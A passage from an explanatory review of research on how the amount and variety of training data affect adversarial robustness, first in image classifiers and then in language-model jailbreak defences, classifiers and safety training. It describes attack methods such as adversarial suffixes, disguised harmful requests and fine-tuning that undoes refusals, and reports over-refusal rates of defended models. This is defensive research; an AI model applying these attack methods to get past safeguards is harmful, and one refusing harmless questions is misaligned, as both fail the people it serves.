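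They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. It ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. For a network with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ images with FID $F$, they predict a loss of

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{B\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+E\,(1+F)^{0.16},$$

with $A=6.69$, $B=9.89$ and $E=0.48$. The first term is the loss from limited network size and the second is the loss from limited data. The last term is a floor that neither can lower. Worse images raise this floor and leave less for additional images to improve.

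The small exponents mean slow progress. Halving the data term takes about 20 times as many images, and halving the size term takes about 18 times as many parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line that converts loss into robust accuracy, $1.2575-0.7496L$. Together, the two formulas give these predictions for their largest network and best generator:

| Training images | Predicted robust accuracy |
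|---|---|
| 5 million | 62.9% |
| 100 million | 71.0% |
| 1 billion | 74.3% |
| Unlimited | 79.1% |
| Unlimited, with a network of unlimited size | 83.7% |
| The same, with perfect images | 89.8% |

Increasing the data twentyfold initially raises accuracy under attack by 8 points, but a further tenfold increase adds only about 3. These figures are for an attack slightly weaker than AutoAttack, which typically lowers accuracy by another point.

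Each image appeared only once, so a larger dataset also meant longer training. At the batch sizes used, 5 million images correspond to about 4,900 updates and 100 million to about 49,000. The formula therefore cannot separate the benefit of new images from that of more updates. The size study in adversarial arithmetic instead kept the number of updates fixed and let repetition vary.

Using computing power better did help. For the same computation as the 70.69% network, the recommended design was a smaller network trained on more images. This network had 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and reached 71.59%.

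The largest run used a network with 366 million parameters and 300 million distinct synthetic images, some of which appeared twice. Training used 500 million examples in total, with one original CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones, so each original image must have appeared about 1,250 times. The network reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. Another network trained only on synthetic images reached 71.7%, so the repeated originals were not essential to good results.

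### The predicted plateau near 90%

According to the formula, robust accuracy would stay near 90% even with unlimited data, network size and image quality. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacks change an image so much that its label is no longer correct. In one example, an attacked picture of a horse looks like something else to people as well.

They showed three members of their team the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified. The three members' accuracy was 25% lower on these images than on the unaltered versions. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted limit.

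GPT-4 also classified the images. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four participants chose the correct label, or one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most people and the network chose the same wrong class, and the rest showed nothing recognisable. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimated human average to 96.46%.

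The two limits match closely, which is suggestive, but both are uncertain. The formula's limit of 90% is an extrapolation from networks that scored below 75%. A second formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to the same experiments has a higher floor, which converts in the same way to a limit of about 87%. The human estimate comes from three colleagues looking at tiny images that an attacker had optimised against a network, not against people.

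The invalid images are stronger evidence that perfect robust accuracy is the wrong target for this benchmark. The researchers found that the attacks used in training can also produce images that no longer fit their labels. These images may affect training, and adding more data would not correct their labels.

Scaling alone is an impractical way to reach the limit, whatever its exact value. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

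### The record since 2024

RobustBench still ranked the network with 73.71% robust accuracy first for CIFAR-10 in 2026. A later method, MeanSparse, adds a step to the trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal features. This raises its robust accuracy against AutoAttack to 75.28%, and Bunzel lists it as the most robust CIFAR-10 model based on that score. But an attack adapted to the added step lowers its robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. MeanSparse used no additional training images, so neither score reflects a gain from more data.

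Bunzel also compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The robust networks lose an average of 7.6 points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. The two datasets have the same number of training images, but CIFAR-100 divides them among ten times as many classes. The larger drop on CIFAR-100 is consistent with a shortage of data per class, although the finer distinctions between classes could also explain it.

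### Ordinary training on billions of images

Models that never trained on attacks may still become more robust if they learn from enough ordinary images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested the models on images with visible alterations that left the object recognisable, such as overlaid geometric patterns, colour shifts, blur and artistic renderings. None of the alterations used information from inside the model.

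The attack success rate was on average 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data, and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters. The fitted line for data falls from about 36% at 1.2 million images to about 23% at 22 billion.

Much of that apparent benefit may come from model size, because developers tend to train larger models on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, ten times as much data lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, while ten times as many parameters lowered it by 12.5 points. For models of equal size, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would then lower the success rate by about 2 points.

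Data could still matter more than this comparison suggests, because the models also differ in design and training method. Among CLIP models of the same design, those trained on more images were almost always more robust.

The choice of images also seems to matter. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web came close. Many CLIP models did worse than their dataset size would predict, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the poorer quality of images and captions collected from the web.

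### What does not carry over to language models

The lower bound in the simple model applies to a learner that starts with no information about the classes. Schmidt and colleagues point out that a learner with prior information could need less data. Pretraining supplies a great deal of prior information, and PaLM2-S* could add small numbers before it was trained on any attacks. The theorem therefore does not rule out 500 attacks being enough.

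The theorem's attack also has no close counterpart in text. It works by adding up thousands of tiny changes, which is why the amount of data needed grows with the number of coordinates. A misleading argument is visible text of any length, with no obvious value for $d$ or $\epsilon$, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how many jailbreaks a training set should contain.

The image experiments also measure dataset size by the number of underlying images, while the arithmetic experiment counted fixed attacks. More photographs give a network more examples of what a horse can look like, whereas more attacks like those in the arithmetic experiment, or more synthetic attack prompts, give a language model more examples of how someone might mislead it.

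The fitted numbers do not transfer to fine-tuning on small datasets either. The formulas of Bartoldson and colleagues describe networks trained from scratch on millions of images, and for 500 images they predict a robust accuracy below zero.

The 2020 results may be more relevant as a warning about side effects. In those models, more data worsens the loss of accuracy on unaltered images when robustness requires ignoring useful information. A language model could face a similar conflict if it could resist some attacks only by ignoring parts of a prompt that legitimate users rely on. More examples of those attacks would then teach it to ignore those parts more consistently. No one has shown that the theorems apply to such a case.

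Zimmerli and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is closer to language-model practice because it started from trained networks. They fine-tuned three ResNet50 classifiers for three passes through ImageNet, with geometric patterns overlaid on half of the images. The networks became resistant to patterns with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to patterns in new colours. They had plenty of examples, about 600,000 altered images per pass, but none included the new colours.

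## Number and variety of attacks in language-model training

Attacks added to a language model's training set may repeat familiar patterns or introduce new ones. In the arithmetic experiment, extra attacks did not appreciably improve held-out accuracy. On broader tasks, they often help a great deal, but how much depends on which attacks developers add and which ones they test.

### New attacks in every round

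In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues added attacks to the training data in small batches. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, judging film reviews and choosing the more harmless of two chatbot replies. The attacker searched for a short string of apparently random text that, when added to the end of an input, turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

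The researchers first trained each classifier on 20,000 unaltered examples. In each round of adversarial training, they generated 200 new attacks against the current model, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the unaltered data.

| Round | Attacks in the pool | Attacked examples in training | Unaltered examples in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
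| 2 | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| 3 | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| 4 | 800 | 800 | 200 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

Once the pool held more than 800 attacks, the sampling favoured recent attacks and those with a high loss. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually stayed level or improved. However, the classifier had only one task, so the experiment could not detect side effects such as a lost ability to copy text.

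These results do not isolate the effect of the number of attacks, because each round also added updates and the attacker searched for longer in later rounds, with search steps rising from 8 to 64. Reusing the first 200 attacks for all five rounds would have shown how much the other 800 contributed.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacks, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took so much more computation that they used more computation in total. Howe and colleagues also found that larger models kept whatever advantage they had before adversarial training but did not extend it. Larger models may therefore have needed fewer attacks partly because they started out more robust.

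Developers can also generate more attacks without collecting more text. *Small Data, Big Noise* does this in parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes only a small share of a model's weights. For each training example, *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) computes how the loss depends on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model. It then shifts every number by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

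$$e_{\text{adv}} = e + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_e L).$$

The attack shifts word embeddings using the fast gradient sign method, the same rule that made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. If a shift is so large that it overshoots and lowers the loss, the method divides the shift size $\epsilon$ by ten and tries again. The model trains only on the shifted version of each example, which changes as the weights change, so even a small dataset keeps producing different attacks.

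But all these attacks stay close to the original sentences, so they add no new requests or styles of argument. The Llama model in the first section had also trained on shifted embeddings, and most prompts from a different type of language model still worked on it.

### Attacks in new positions and of new lengths

Howe and colleagues changed one feature of the attack at a time to test how far the protection extended. Training against their main attack also protected models of every size against a weaker method of finding the added text. Training against random strings gave much less protection against the main attack. It lowered the attack's success rate from above 95% to below 75% for small models and helped large ones less.

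The position of the added text mattered more. When the researchers moved it from the end of the input to 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they moved it to the front, no model reliably resisted the attack. They ran this last test with only one random seed because it was expensive, but the failure occurred across model sizes. Training on more attacks at the end of the text would probably not have fixed it, since the models still would not have seen attacks at the front.

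Adversarial training on short attacks can also protect a model against longer ones. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, trained five open language models to refuse harmful requests followed by adversarial strings. Training with strings of 20 tokens reduced the success rate of attacks with strings of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment.

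Their theory predicts that robust error on new inputs depends on

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}},$$

where $M_{\text{test}}$ is the length of the added text in the test and $M_{\text{train}}$ its length in training. Making the test attack four times as long doubles this ratio, and doubling the length in training brings it back to where it was. With 20 tokens in training and 120 in the test, the ratio is 0.55. In the experiments, the attack success rate rose with the ratio, as predicted.

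Fu and colleagues proved the result for a single-layer network, which is much simpler than a chatbot. The network receives a series of numerical examples in its prompt and predicts the next value, while the attacker slightly alters $M$ extra examples at the end. The theory also leaves out constant factors, so it does not imply that training on 11-token attacks would be enough to protect against 120-token attacks.

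This can save developers a lot of computation, because long adversarial strings take so much of it to find. A longer string may be easier to resist at the end of a prompt than at the front because there it looks like more of what the model has already learned to ignore.

### More wordings of the same requests

An attacker can also disguise one harmful request in many ways. Hu and colleagues tested how many of these disguises a model needs to train on. They started with a harmful reply and used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to generate prompts that might have led to it. For each of 100 harmful requests, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept those that worked best against the model they wanted to protect.

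They then trained Llama 3 8B on between 1 and 16 of these prompts per request. New prompts from the same kind of generator still succeeded 54% of the time after training with one prompt per request, and 22% of the time after training with 16.

This comparison resembles the size study in adversarial arithmetic. The training set grew from 100 prompts to 1,600, and Hu and colleagues report using the same number of updates for every model, so each prompt in the smaller set appeared more often. The training and test attacks also came from the same kind of source. But more data clearly helped here. One likely reason is that a harmful request can take far more forms than a false argument about a one-digit sum.

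Even with varied prompts, training still needed a search for damaging changes. Distributional adversarial training includes this step by shifting the embeddings of each generated prompt. When Hu and colleagues left it out, generated prompts succeeded only 23% of the time, but an attack that tries 1,000 random variations of a request, using changes such as scrambled words and odd capital letters, succeeded 88% of the time. With the full method, that attack's success rate was zero.

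Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, also found that both more data and more varied data helped. Their team at Anthropic trained separate models to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Another language model wrote the training examples, guided by a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The researchers then translated these examples, paraphrased them or rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks.

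They compared classifiers at a fixed rate of false alarms. The share of attacks detected rose substantially with the amount of training data and generally rose with the number of transformations. The comparison of transformations used a quarter of the usual amount of training text. If that amount stayed the same throughout, as their description suggests, the improvement in that comparison came from variety alone.

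The test attacks included 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques and transformations that Sharma and colleagues had left out of training. The final classifiers raised the share of attempts blocked from 14% to 95%. However, all the attempts concerned the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so the test covered few topics. The researchers also chose the detection thresholds using their collection of jailbreak attempts, which may slightly inflate the result.

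They had turned to classifiers partly because training the chatbot itself on successful attacks did not reliably generalise. In preliminary experiments, for example, resistance learned from ordinary text did not always extend to requests involving code.

### The coverage argument

Hu and colleagues argue that varied prompts help because they cover more kinds of attack. If a training set contains no past-tense prompts, for instance, the model may refuse a heavily optimised attack but still answer the same request phrased in the past tense. A good generator could supply the missing prompts.

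Their theorem limits how much can go wrong when developers train on generated prompts instead of real ones. For a harmful reply $y$, let $q(x\mid y)$ be the true distribution of prompts that lead to it and $p(x\mid y)$ the generator's distribution. The total variation distance between the two is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of prompts. If this distance averages at most $\varepsilon$ over harmful replies, and the robust loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

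$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{gen}}|\le 2M\varepsilon.$$

$R_{\text{pop}}$ is the average robust loss over true prompts, and $R_{\text{gen}}$ is the average over generated ones. For any one reply, replacing the true prompts with generated ones changes the average loss by at most $2M$ times the distance between the two distributions. Averaging over all harmful replies proves the bound.

For example, with $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two averages differ by at most 0.2, so a model that does very well on the generator's prompts must do fairly well on real ones. But Hu and colleagues assume that the generator is accurate enough, and the theorem gives no way to check this.

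The bound does not depend on the number of examples, because it compares two averages over unlimited prompts. It therefore cannot be used to determine whether 16 prompts per request are enough. Hu and colleagues cite the fall from 54% to 22% as evidence for the theorem, but taking more prompts from the same generator makes the sample more representative of the generator without changing $\varepsilon$. The formula $U(n)$ for missing attack patterns, introduced earlier to explain flat validation accuracy, describes this effect more directly.

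The theorem also does not account for the filtering step. Keeping only the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000 deliberately makes the training set different from the generator's usual output.

### Choosing which attacks to train on

That filtering made a large difference to robustness, measured as the share of harmful requests for which the generated prompts failed. Hu and colleagues compared models trained on the most and least effective prompts, after adjusting for how often each model answered harmless requests.

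| Generated prompts per request | Robustness |
|---|---|
| 16 least effective | 39% |
| 1 effective | 46% |
| 16 most effective | 78% |

Training on one effective prompt helped more than training on 16 that failed even against an undefended model, so not just any additional text about harmful requests would have given the same benefit. The comparison does not isolate the effect of variety, because the researchers selected prompts by effectiveness and did not match the two groups for variation in wording.

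The result may help explain why 500 attacks were enough in the arithmetic experiment, where even the smallest set contained only attacks that had already worked on the target model.

Developers can also select examples using the model's internal activity. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to predict from this activity whether a model that reasons before answering would refuse. In poorly protected models, the predicted chance of refusal was high for much of the reasoning but dropped sharply just before the answer. These models seemed to recognise harmful requests but comply anyway.

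The researchers scored 40,000 safety examples by the size of this drop and fine-tuned two models on the 700 with the largest drops. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the models on the whole set, on examples chosen by keyword rules, and on examples chosen by an existing safety classifier. The table shows attack success rates on plain harmful requests and on jailbreaks, for models with 8 billion and 7 billion parameters.

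| Selection | Examples | Plain requests, 8B | Plain requests, 7B | Jailbreaks, 8B | Jailbreaks, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Whole set | 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Safety classifier | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Largest drop | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

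Yin and colleagues describe the results from 700 examples as comparable to those from the full set. Training on the 700 examples produced most of the improvement, but two to six times as many attacks succeeded as after training on the full set. For jailbreaks against the smaller model, the success rate was 6% with 700 examples and 1% with the full set.

The comparison does not include 700 examples chosen at random, so it is hard to tell whether careful selection helped or whether any 700 would have done nearly as well. The method also selects from the full set, so it reduces training time but not the work of collecting data.

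Training on fewer examples damaged reasoning less. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, the two models lost 2.0 and 2.5 percentage points after training on the full set, but 1.0 and 0.7 after training on the 700 examples. The smaller losses may be due to the shorter training run as well as to better examples. The main comparison does not measure over-refusal, which can be worse after training on a very small safety set.

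### Harmless examples and the cost in refusals

Better coverage of attacks did not prevent over-refusal in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The table shows how often at least one of five kinds of attack succeeded on a harmful request and how many harmless XSTest prompts each model answered.

| Model | Training | Any attack succeeded | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No adversarial training | 100% | 66.0% |
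| Llama 3 8B | Shifted embeddings only | 88% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Generated prompts and shifted embeddings | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No adversarial training | 100% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Shifted embeddings only | 93% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Generated prompts and shifted embeddings | 18% | 46.4% |

The generated prompts made Llama much more robust without adding to the over-refusal that ordinary adversarial training had caused, but Qwen lost a further 8 points with them.

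Increasing the number of prompts per request from 1 to 16 barely affected over-refusal, and Llama answered around 40% of harmless prompts at every size. In the main experiments, half of the training data was ordinary conversation. If the researchers kept that share in the size comparison, the result fits the Manacá project's finding that over-refusal depends heavily on the proportion of general data.

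Some of the robustness in the size comparison may have come from greater caution. Two Llama models were trained on 16 prompts per request, one in the size comparison and one in the main results. The model in the main results answered slightly more of the harmless prompts (46.4%), and the generated attacks succeeded against it 32% of the time, compared with 22% for the model in the size comparison.

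In Constitutional Classifiers, harmless examples also improved the detection of attacks. Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers trained with and without the harmless examples generated from the constitution, keeping a fixed collection of other harmless text in both cases. The generated examples raised detection by more than 40%. Detection was measured at a fixed rate of false alarms, so a classifier that misclassifies harmless chemistry as weapons-related needs a higher threshold to stay within that rate, and the higher threshold lets more attacks through.

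The generated examples covered harmless chemistry, harmless questions on other subjects, and harmful questions unrelated to chemistry, which this classifier was supposed to ignore. Leaving out any one of these groups made the classifiers worse.

More attacks did not always help. For an earlier system, the researchers used a language model to invent new jailbreaks, and adding these to the training data improved the classifiers. They left such data out of the later system because the "harmless" examples that came with it were too similar to forbidden content and would have made it harder for the classifiers to tell the two apart.

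People tried to break the earlier system for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a jailbreak that worked on all ten target questions, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The later system raised the chatbot's refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points on ordinary traffic, but by 3.4 points on users' chemistry questions. Its false-alarm rate on a set of graduate-level chemistry questions was 26%. A system can therefore have a low average rate of over-refusal and still refuse many harmless questions close to the forbidden topic.

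### Safety training that survives further fine-tuning

Sometimes the effect of dataset size appears only after the model is trained again. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B safety training on sets of 22,500 to 65,600 examples. Like the Manacá project, they used direct preference optimisation, on pairs of replies that people had ranked. This training was broader than adversarial fine-tuning because not all the prompts were attacks.

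The researchers then fine-tuned each model on harmless school mathematics problems and gave it 100 plain harmful requests. The update counts below follow from their batch size of 128 and three passes through each set.

| Safety examples | Updates in safety training | Harmful replies before mathematics training | Harmful replies after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | about 530 | 0% | 53% |
| 32,800 | about 770 | 0% | 32% |
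| 45,000 | about 1,050 | 1% | 36% |
| 65,600 | about 1,540 | 0% | 15% |

Before the mathematics training, the four models looked equally safe. Afterwards, the model trained on the least safety data gave harmful replies more than three times as often as the one trained on the most. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect. Its text gives a harmful-reply rate of 33% instead of 53% for the smallest set, and a separate table gives 47% for the smallest set and 11% for the largest. All three versions show a substantial benefit from the largest set.

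The larger sets also meant longer training, so these results do not separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more updates. Longer training may move a model further from the point at which it starts to comply, even if the additional examples teach it nothing new.

More safety data also did not always reduce harmful replies. After fine-tuning on general instructions, Llama's rate of harmful replies was 69% with the smallest safety set and 32% with the largest. But after fine-tuning on 10 examples designed to make it obey every request, the rate was 84.3% with the larger set and 69.3% with the smaller one. With more safety data, Mistral 7B's rate rose from 12% to 22% after the mathematics training but fell after the other two kinds of fine-tuning.

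Perin and colleagues also made safety training last better without more data or further training. They identified the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights and pushed the weights further in those directions. For the Llama model with 22,500 safety examples, this reduced harmful replies after the mathematics training from 47% to 13%, close to the 11% for the model with 65,600. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the reduction was much smaller, from 69% to 56%.

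This experiment suggests that the adversarial arithmetic models trained on 500 and 30,000 attacks could have resisted new attacks equally well but differed in how easily further training would undo that resistance. Freeman and colleagues do not report testing this.

### Why estimates of the amount needed disagree

These studies differ widely on how much data is enough, mainly because they test different attacks. A model that already recognises harmful requests may need few examples to refuse them when they are stated plainly, which would explain how 10 examples could activate refusal in a reasoning model. It needs more to refuse the same requests in many disguises, because attackers can exploit any disguise missing from training. If the test attack differs from every training attack in some important way, such as its position in the text, adding more examples of the training attacks may never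 be enough.

The number of attempts in a test matters too. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $u$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is then

$$1-(1-u)^k.$$

| Success rate of one attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

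Raising a model's accuracy on single attacks from 99% to 99.9% is a small change by that measure, but it cuts the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 independent attempts from 63% to 10%. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the actual difference is usually smaller.

Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of its attempts works, and some of their attacks make 1,000 attempts per request. Held-out accuracy in the arithmetic experiment counts each attack separately. A larger training set could therefore look valuable by Hu and colleagues' measure and useless by held-out accuracy, even if it had the same effect on the model.

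How much training is enough also depends on the attacker's effort. Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate as adversarial training continued. For every model size, doubling the training computation less than doubled the computation the attacker needed, so the attacker would gain if both sides doubled their computation. This advantage was smaller for larger models, and they suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack if the trend continues beyond the sizes they tested.
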